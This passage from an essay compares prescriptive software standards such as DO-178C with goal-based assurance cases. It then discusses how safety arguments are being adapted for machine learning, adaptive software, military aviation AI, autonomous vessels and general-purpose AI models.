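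Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that people relied on coverage partly because nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality. Coverage is a limited substitute because it measures only code that exists, so it can't reveal a condition that designers never thought to include. The braking software at Warsaw, for example, could have had complete MC/DC and still kept the brakes from engaging.

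MC/DC also has a reputation for being expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, reported an early industry survey in which many developers thought the cost exorbitant. That was their opinion rather than a measurement of the cost, and the benefit is no better documented. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, noted that people disagreed about how effective MC/DC testing was and that there was little public data on it.

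### Comparing the approaches on the five criteria

The York team judged the assurance case stronger on rationale because it explains why each item of evidence matters, while DO-178C leaves most of its reasons implicit. Later work strongly supports this. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the assurance case implicit in DO-178C, using only the guidance and its supporting documents, and could find no stated reason for some objectives. Members of the DO-178C committee had generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed much less about the reasons, and least of all about why an objective belonged at a particular level.

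If nobody can explain what an objective is for, a developer who wants to do something different will find it hard to show that the alternative serves the same purpose.

In the comparison, DO-178C was more predictable than an assurance case, an advantage Kelly had already acknowledged in prescriptive standards. Someone writing an assurance case can't be sure what an assessor will find convincing. The York team cited its argument patterns as a way to make assurance cases more predictable, but Hawkins and colleagues had found that people unfamiliar with the patterns struggled to apply them and needed better teaching material.

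The advantage of DO-178C may also be smaller than it looks, because the standard makes the list of tasks predictable but not necessarily the assessor's decision. Habli, who co-wrote the 2013 study, had written a year earlier with Ian Dodd that auditing airborne software was time-consuming and its outcome "unpredictable". They blamed this on how critical and complex the software is (Dodd and Habli, 2012, *Safety certification of airborne software*). Holloway and Graydon suggested another cause, which is that DO-178C is not always clear about how developers must demonstrate the quality of their documents, and assessors may interpret the requirement differently. They also mentioned anecdotal reports that the effort needed to win approval varied.

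Clarity and ease of review depend on what the reader wants to know. An assessor can go through DO-178C's tables of objectives to check that a developer has done the required work, but the GSN diagram is more helpful for understanding how a test result relates to the brakes.

However, the diagram may look better for a small textbook system than it would for a real project. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people who worked on safety-critical software, including two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. Seven of the nine said the clear structure of assurance cases helped people communicate. One assessor said it let regulators tell a manufacturer more precisely what was wrong. But the participants rated navigating and understanding large assurance cases as the greatest difficulty,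 followed by keeping them up to date as the software changed.

They also worried that the approach was too "flexible", because a manufacturer could overlook or omit an aspect of safety. These findings are only suggestive. The researchers invited 45 people through personal contacts, conferences and workshops, so the nine who agreed probably had more interest in assurance cases than most engineers. The researchers also did not ask a comparable group about DO-178C.

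Effort is the criterion with the least evidence, since the York team did not measure how much work either approach takes. If the two share most of their evidence, the main extra work in an assurance case should be writing and maintaining the argument. The difficulty practitioners reported in managing changes suggests that maintenance could take a lot of work, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure effort either.

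### The evidence the approaches share

The York team took eight items of evidence from the assurance case and looked for a DO-178C objective to match each one. They found matches for all but the fault tree for the whole system, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Whole-system fault trees are outside the scope of DO-178C.

One of the seven matches is weak. The team paired the assurance case's software hazard analysis with a DO-178C objective, but acknowledged that DO-178C does not require any explicit software hazard analysis. A developer could therefore meet the objective and still have nothing to put in that part of the assurance case.

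Without this pairing, six of the eight items overlap, and the other two are hazard analyses. So the approaches largely agree on how to check that software meets its requirements, but differ on whether software engineers must also look for ways it could be dangerous. This difference concerns York's fourth principle, that developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour.

The count also doesn't show how many DO-178C objectives the assurance case would satisfy, so a developer can't conclude from it that a good assurance case would pass a DO-178C audit.

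Aircraft makers address hazards in a separate safety analysis of the aircraft rather than through DO-178, which is why Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, described DO-178B as being about correctness, not safety. Holloway and Graydon explained how this could be reasonable. Software developers must report any "derived requirements", which arise during software design, to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. If those people eventually supply every requirement that safety depends on, software that meets its requirements will be safe enough. Holloway and Graydon thought some critics of DO-178C seemed unaware of this arrangement.

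Keeping safety assessment separate from software development depends on good communication, though. If the braking designers decided to ignore sudden changes in the pedal reading to filter out electrical noise, the safety assessors would have to realise that a pilot stamping on the brakes could produce the same signal. A software hazard study would lead the designers to consider this themselves. Holloway and Graydon questioned whether the two activities could remain separate as software took over more functions and became harder to disentangle from the rest of the aircraft.

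In an earlier paper, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards*, Evans and Kelly (2008) assessed civil standards against four principles they found in the defence standard: managing hazards and risks, matching evidence to the system's risk and complexity, giving focused and traceable arguments, and managing safety. They grouped DO-178B with ARP4754 and ARP4761, the guidance on developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety. Aircraft makers use these documents together, so comparing an assurance case with the group is fairer than comparing it with the software guidance alone. The fault tree from the 2013 study would have had a counterpart in the group, because ARP4761 covers fault tree analysis.

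### Two ways to combine them

The York team proposed two ways to combine the standard with an assurance case. In one, developers use the standard to choose their evidence and the assurance case to explain what it contributes to safety. For the brakes, they would still carry out the MC/DC tests required at Level A, but would also have to show which claims about braking the tests support. They would then notice if a claim had no evidence, or if a costly activity supported nothing important.

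Developers may collect the evidence first and then write an argument to fit it. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025), the lead author of the 2013 study, lists assurance after the fact among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins argues that improving the process of producing safety cases will help more than new notations and tools. An assurance case can therefore make up for DO-178C's missing rationale only if developers write it early enough to affect their work.

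In the other combination, developers use an assurance case to justify departing from the standard. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. A developer who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. An assurance case could explain why a different method gives as much confidence as DO-178C.

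Off-the-shelf software is an obvious candidate, because the buyer often can't obtain records of how the supplier developed it. RTCA, the standards organisation that publishes DO-178C, is also working on a more conventional solution. Its *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software as in preparation. If the supplement succeeds, fewer developers will need to argue for an exception.

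The nuclear industry has some practical experience of combining the approaches. British regulators expect evidence that a supplier followed good practice and recognised standards, as well as independent checks on the finished product. In *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, Guerra and Sheridan (2014) found advantages in using both approaches even for systems that need only modest reliability, such as those allowed to fail once in every 10 or 100 times they have to act. They drew on their work as consultants on such systems.

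Their most useful comparison is between two kinds of instrument with missing development records. In one, the manufacturer worked carefully but has since lost the documents or the staff. Testing, analysis of the code and years of experience in the field may make up for the missing records. In the other, development was haphazard and nobody kept proper track of versions. The same tests are much less convincing here, because the assessor can't be sure they apply to the version on sale.

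This goes further than the 2013 hypothesis. It suggests that product evidence can replace some process evidence, but that a minimum of process control is necessary before anyone can trust the product evidence. Guerra and Sheridan described their own consultancy's methods, using examples they had modified and merged, so their paper illustrates how the combination can work but not how often it does.

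### The missing data on cost and safety

The York team had a stake in the outcome of the 2013 study because its members had developed the assurance case method they were testing. They knew how to use the patterns, so they probably produced a better argument than an average supplier would. They did not favour their own method on every criterion, but a stronger test would have had separate teams of ordinary engineers work on the brakes and independent assessors judge the results.

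The choice of methods also made the two approaches look more alike. The assurance case followed a detailed template, while DO-178C allows developers to agree on alternative methods with certifiers. A loosely written assurance case and a rigid standard would probably have had less in common.

A paper exercise also could not show which approach produces safer brakes. Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that software safety standards work, and no general agreement on what "work" means. It could mean that a standard limits uncertainty about safety, prevents particular mistakes, keeps out incompetent developers or gives certifiers the power to demand improvements. Each meaning would require a different study, and finding out which standard works better would not establish whether the improvement was worth its cost.

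Companies hold most of the relevant records and may refuse to share them because they fear helping competitors or attracting legal claims. Even the records that researchers can obtain may not be comparable, because one company might log every defect and another only those it finds after the first round of testing. Graydon and Holloway suggested that a trusted intermediary could collect the data, remove identifying details and pass it to researchers.

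## What the debate implies for regulating new technologies

Committees write prescriptive standards from experience, so they have little to prescribe for a new technology. A regulator who does not want to forbid the technology can ask the developer to argue that it is safe.

Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, called traditional certification "a barrier to innovation" and advocated a goal-based approach. That year, Kelly was working on a related problem in a York project for NASA on flight control software that adapts to events. Alexander, Hall-May, Kelly and colleagues (2007) explained in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* that they had focused their survey on British defence standards partly because these allow "non-standard" arguments.

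The reviewer also lacks experience with a new technology, which is a problem for this argument from novelty. Someone reviewing a conventional braking system can compare it with earlier ones and knows what tends to go wrong, but the first person to review an autonomous vehicle must rely mostly on what the developer says. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, noted that engineers had to divide work between people and autonomous machines without the "long-standing exemplars" available for other systems. They were writing about designers, but reviewers need such examples at least as much.

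The same paper gives two examples of arguments an inexperienced reviewer might accept. A developer may claim that a human supervisor will step in if the machine fails. That claim needs its own argument, because operators of nuclear and chemical plants struggle to stay alert through quiet periods and then have to intervene with little practice. A developer may also point out that an uncrewed aircraft has no crew to kill, which leaves a margin under a fixed limit on risk to life. The designer can use that margin to justify a less reliable component, but only once, and the three authors thought many people tried to use it "again and again".

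### Why machine learning makes both problems harder

With machine learning, engineers train a system on examples, which replace part of the usual written specification because nobody can list, for example, every arrangement of pixels that should count as a small boat. Kurd and Kelly pointed out in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that a limited number of examples must represent the whole of the desired behaviour. Training produces a large set of numerical weights, and people generally cannot tell how the network will behave by reading them.

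The NASA project's report explained why a conventional software standard is inadequate for neural networks. The "engine" of a neural network is an ordinary program that applies whatever rules the network has learned. A developer could write the engine to DO-178B's highest level and still not know what the aircraft would do, because that depends on the learned rules. The engine also does much the same arithmetic whatever the network's weights are, so tests could achieve full structural coverage (MC/DC) of the engine and reveal almost nothing about what the network had learned.

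A goal-based standard avoids demanding the wrong evidence, but the developer still has to find the right evidence. Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for a network in a safety-critical role:

- It performs the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

They said that earlier attempts to justify neural networks had relied mostly on good test results, and that a highly critical use would also need analysis of the network, which they did not claim to have. At the time, neural networks in safety-related work typically only gave advice, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. British defence standards already accepted safety cases, so the main obstacle was producing such an argument rather than getting permission to make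 one.

Software that keeps learning in service creates a further difficulty, since the system in use may no longer be the one the regulator approved. Kurd and Kelly suggested that developers might have to stop the learning before deployment. They later tried changing the network itself, and in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) they defined a constrained type of neural network whose behaviour engineers could describe in meaningful terms and therefore analyse. They had already recognised that too many constraints could remove the performance that made a neural network attractive.

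For the NASA project, Alexander and colleagues considered comparing an adaptive flight controller with a conventional one. The adaptive controller should behave much like the conventional one in normal flight and in abnormal conditions that the conventional one can handle. It should also remain safe in some conditions that the conventional one cannot handle, such as flight with a damaged wing. Engineers could check the similarity by running the two controllers side by side. With a damaged wing, the conventional controller would provide no safe behaviour for comparison, so the report proposed simulating assumed kinds of damage. The comparison is therefore less convincing for the conditions in which the adaptive controller is meant to improve safety.

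### An assurance case that changes with the software

Kelly later worked on keeping an assurance case up to date while software changes itself. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017), with Kelly as last author, describes a method called ENTRUST. Before deployment, engineers model the controller, the part of the software that decides when to change the system's settings, and use a tool to check every state the model can reach. This can show, for example, that the controller never gets stuck. They then write the assurance argument in GSN, leaving gaps for evidence that depends on conditions in service. When conditions change, the controller calculates which settings would meet the requirements, picks the best and puts the results of the calculation into the gaps.

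The researchers tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors for measuring the ocean. It had to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres while its sensors used no more than 120 joules. If it could not find suitable settings within two seconds of a change, it had to stop.

In one test, the third sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller checked 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, rejected those that broke a requirement, and chose the one that scored best on a formula balancing energy against time. It turned on the first sensor, turned off the third, and raised the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. With its old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements in 10 metres.

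The second system was a prototype for currency trading that chose among outside suppliers for six services. It had 64 possible combinations and placed no trade if none was acceptable. In both systems, the controller made the right choices in every scenario tested and checked all the options in less than about two seconds. The time grew exponentially with the number of options, so the researchers judged this version suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations.

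These results show that an assurance case can be kept up to date as software changes, when engineers have listed the possible changes beforehand. This is very different from assuring a neural network that learns new behaviour. Calinescu and colleagues also assumed that the underlying system and its requirements were correct, so their method does not address mistakes like the one at Warsaw. They evaluated the method themselves, in simulation, and acknowledged that they still lacked the industrial evidence they would need before approaching a regulator.

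The method would change the reviewer's job as well. Nobody can review a new safety case in two seconds, so a regulator would have to approve the argument template and the software that completes it. The researchers suggested that auditors could examine past versions and that human operators could approve major changes. This would save a lot of repeated work, but every version of the case would omit any hazard missing from the template.

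### The 2025 military aviation notice

Britain's Military Aviation Authority has put much of the argument from novelty into official guidance. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice warns that AI differs from ordinary software, especially in its detailed requirements and how engineers verify them, and that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. It states that it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving these issues "without architectural mitigation".

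Architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the system to depend less on the AI. For example, a monitor built by traditional methods could block any command outside safe limits. The monitor is familiar technology, so its developer can follow DO-178C even if nobody has an equivalent standard for the AI. A regulator does not have to treat a whole aircraft as novel because one component is. But somebody has to set the monitor's limits correctly. The braking software at Warsaw was a conventional safeguard of this kind, and it stopped the pilots from braking when they needed to.

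The notice is more specific about procedure than about technical evidence. An applicant with a certified aircraft should raise a "certification review item" to agree with the regulator how to assure the AI. The notice recommends that early uses of machine learning rely on large, high-quality datasets and on models that stay fixed once trained. It warns that adaptive systems would bring significant certification challenges until people better understand how to assure them. Kurd and Kelly had suggested a similar approach, though the notice does not cite them.

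Applicants must still argue that the AI performs well enough. They should set clear performance targets and show that the AI meets them, with confidence that matches the risk. If the AI replaces existing software or a human decision, the old targets may still be acceptable, and they may then be able to argue that the new system is at least equivalent overall.

Equivalence is attractive because it gives an inexperienced reviewer something familiar to compare with, but it depends on knowing what the old system did, which is difficult when the old system was a person. The 2009 paper by Alexander and colleagues described research on the paper strips that air traffic controllers used to track flights. In one experiment, controllers had few problems working without strips for a short time, but a later study of their working practices revealed uses the experiment had missed. The Military Aviation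 Authority expects AI to act as a virtual "co-controller" that helps detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. Such a system could meet every recorded target and still fail to do something useful that nobody had recorded.

For help with the argument, the notice points applicants to several sources, including Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from York. AMLAS combines a process for developing machine learning with reusable safety case patterns, an idea from Kelly's early research. It gives developers steps to follow and reviewers a standard structure, which should ease the shortage of exemplars. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), also from York, covers complete autonomous systems. Kelly is not among its authors, so it is better read as former colleagues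 extending the approach than as Kelly's own view.

None of this is settled practice yet. The notice also recommends guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The first version of that guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), described itself as "a first step" towards recognised good practice. European and American standards bodies were still developing a process standard for aviation AI when the notice came out.

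### Autonomous vessels and the purpose of old rules

Naval regulators already have a large body of rules for crewed ships. The Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) requires defence vessels to follow these rules where they can. The rules for autopilots are mature, but a vessel that chooses and carries out its own manoeuvres does not fit the existing framework. If an autonomous vessel cannot comply with a rule directly, its operator must identify the rule's purpose and show that the vessel achieves it at least as well as a crewed ship would.

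For example, a small vessel with nobody aboard may be unable to take on people in distress at sea. Under the guide, its operator does not breach the duty to help them for that reason alone. But remote controllers who learn of an emergency must tell the authorities, and may have to keep the vessel in place as a communications hub for rescuers.

The collision regulations are less negotiable. The ministry applies them to every autonomous system it registers as a vessel, and leaves the developer to show that the vessel, or the wider system controlling it, can comply. It also expects more evidence for vessels that operate with more autonomy or farther from their operators.

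This approach reflects Kelly's view that a prescriptive rule contains somebody else's safety argument. The operator has to recover the argument and make it again for a different kind of ship. That works for rescue at sea because the purpose of the rule is obvious. It would be harder with some of the objectives in DO-178C, for which Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason. Regulators who want to use equivalence for future technologies would therefore benefit from recording why they write each rule.

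### Making approval less bespoke

Case-by-case approval is slow, and Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) want to move away from it. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, presented at a Royal Institution of Naval Architects conference, they observe that most autonomous vessels so far have been approved through individual arguments for limited operations. In 2024 the ministry expected a mandatory version of a common international code in 2028, but a year later Barker and colleagues gave the date as 2032.

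They propose adapting the electronics standard IEC 61508 using a 2024 technical report on AI from the same standards body. Engineers would analyse hazards and set safety targets as they do now. They would then check the AI at three stages: collecting the data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage they would define the properties they want, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. Higher safety targets would require more rigorous work.

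The technical report also classifies AI systems by how well existing standards cover them. A system that follows fixed, hand-written rules may need nothing beyond those standards. A machine-learning system that recognises objects from radar and camera data would typically need extra requirements and methods.

Barker and colleagues would keep the safety case for the whole vessel and use the adapted standard to produce the evidence about AI, so they are not proposing a return to pure prescription. The York team recommended this combination, among others, in 2013. Reviewers would see the same kinds of evidence for each vessel and could learn from them, which answers much of the McMaster group's complaint about one-off cases.

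Choosing the acceptance criteria is harder. Barker and colleagues illustrate their approach with a collision avoidance system, but one example cannot establish that a network meeting the criteria will avoid collisions. They find AMLAS unready for the most critical uses and too focused on failures specific to machine learning, such as those caused by poor data. Their own approach also needs evidence that its methods work for such critical uses.

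### General-purpose AI and the evidence for safety cases

Interest in safety cases has spread to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. According to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, an article on the forum LessWrong, researchers have been writing "sketches" of possible safety cases, and some companies are attempting early versions for models in use. Supporters value the flexibility of safety cases and think they could help people with different interests coordinate. The article reports that experts disagree about whether safety cases will make these systems substantially safer.

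The systems in Kelly's co-authored papers had defined jobs, such as controlling an aircraft or surveying the sea. People can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never considered, so the developer has to restrict those uses or argue that a much wider range of them is safe. The definition of a safety case still applies, but it is harder to satisfy.

Experience in the industries that already use safety cases does not settle whether they would help with new technologies. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) called the evidence for their value "poor" and warned that the field risked a "crisis of legitimacy". All three worked at York, which had done much to promote safety cases, so they were hardly hostile critics. They thought the useful question was whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. The alternatives may be especially weak for a new technology,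 which could be a reason to use a safety case but not to place much confidence in the result.

They also regarded confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases. It could be a particular problem for machine learning, because a developer can usually find plenty of tests that a model does well on, while the dangerous failures may be rare and hard to look for. In 2025, Hawkins replied to this kind of criticism with a method that requires developers to search for ways the system may be unsafe. The military aviation notice similarly calls for continued monitoring in service for evidence against the safety case. Both would give a reviewer more to assess than a collection of successful tests, if the developer reports what the search finds.

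Reviewers will gain experience faster if they can see one another's safety cases. Habli and colleagues found that few examples were public and that organisations had reported very little reuse of argument patterns, mainly because few people publish their experiences. Companies may have commercial or security reasons for keeping them private. But if every regulator sees only its own applicants' arguments, the exemplars that Kelly and colleagues found missing in 2009 will take much longer to build up.
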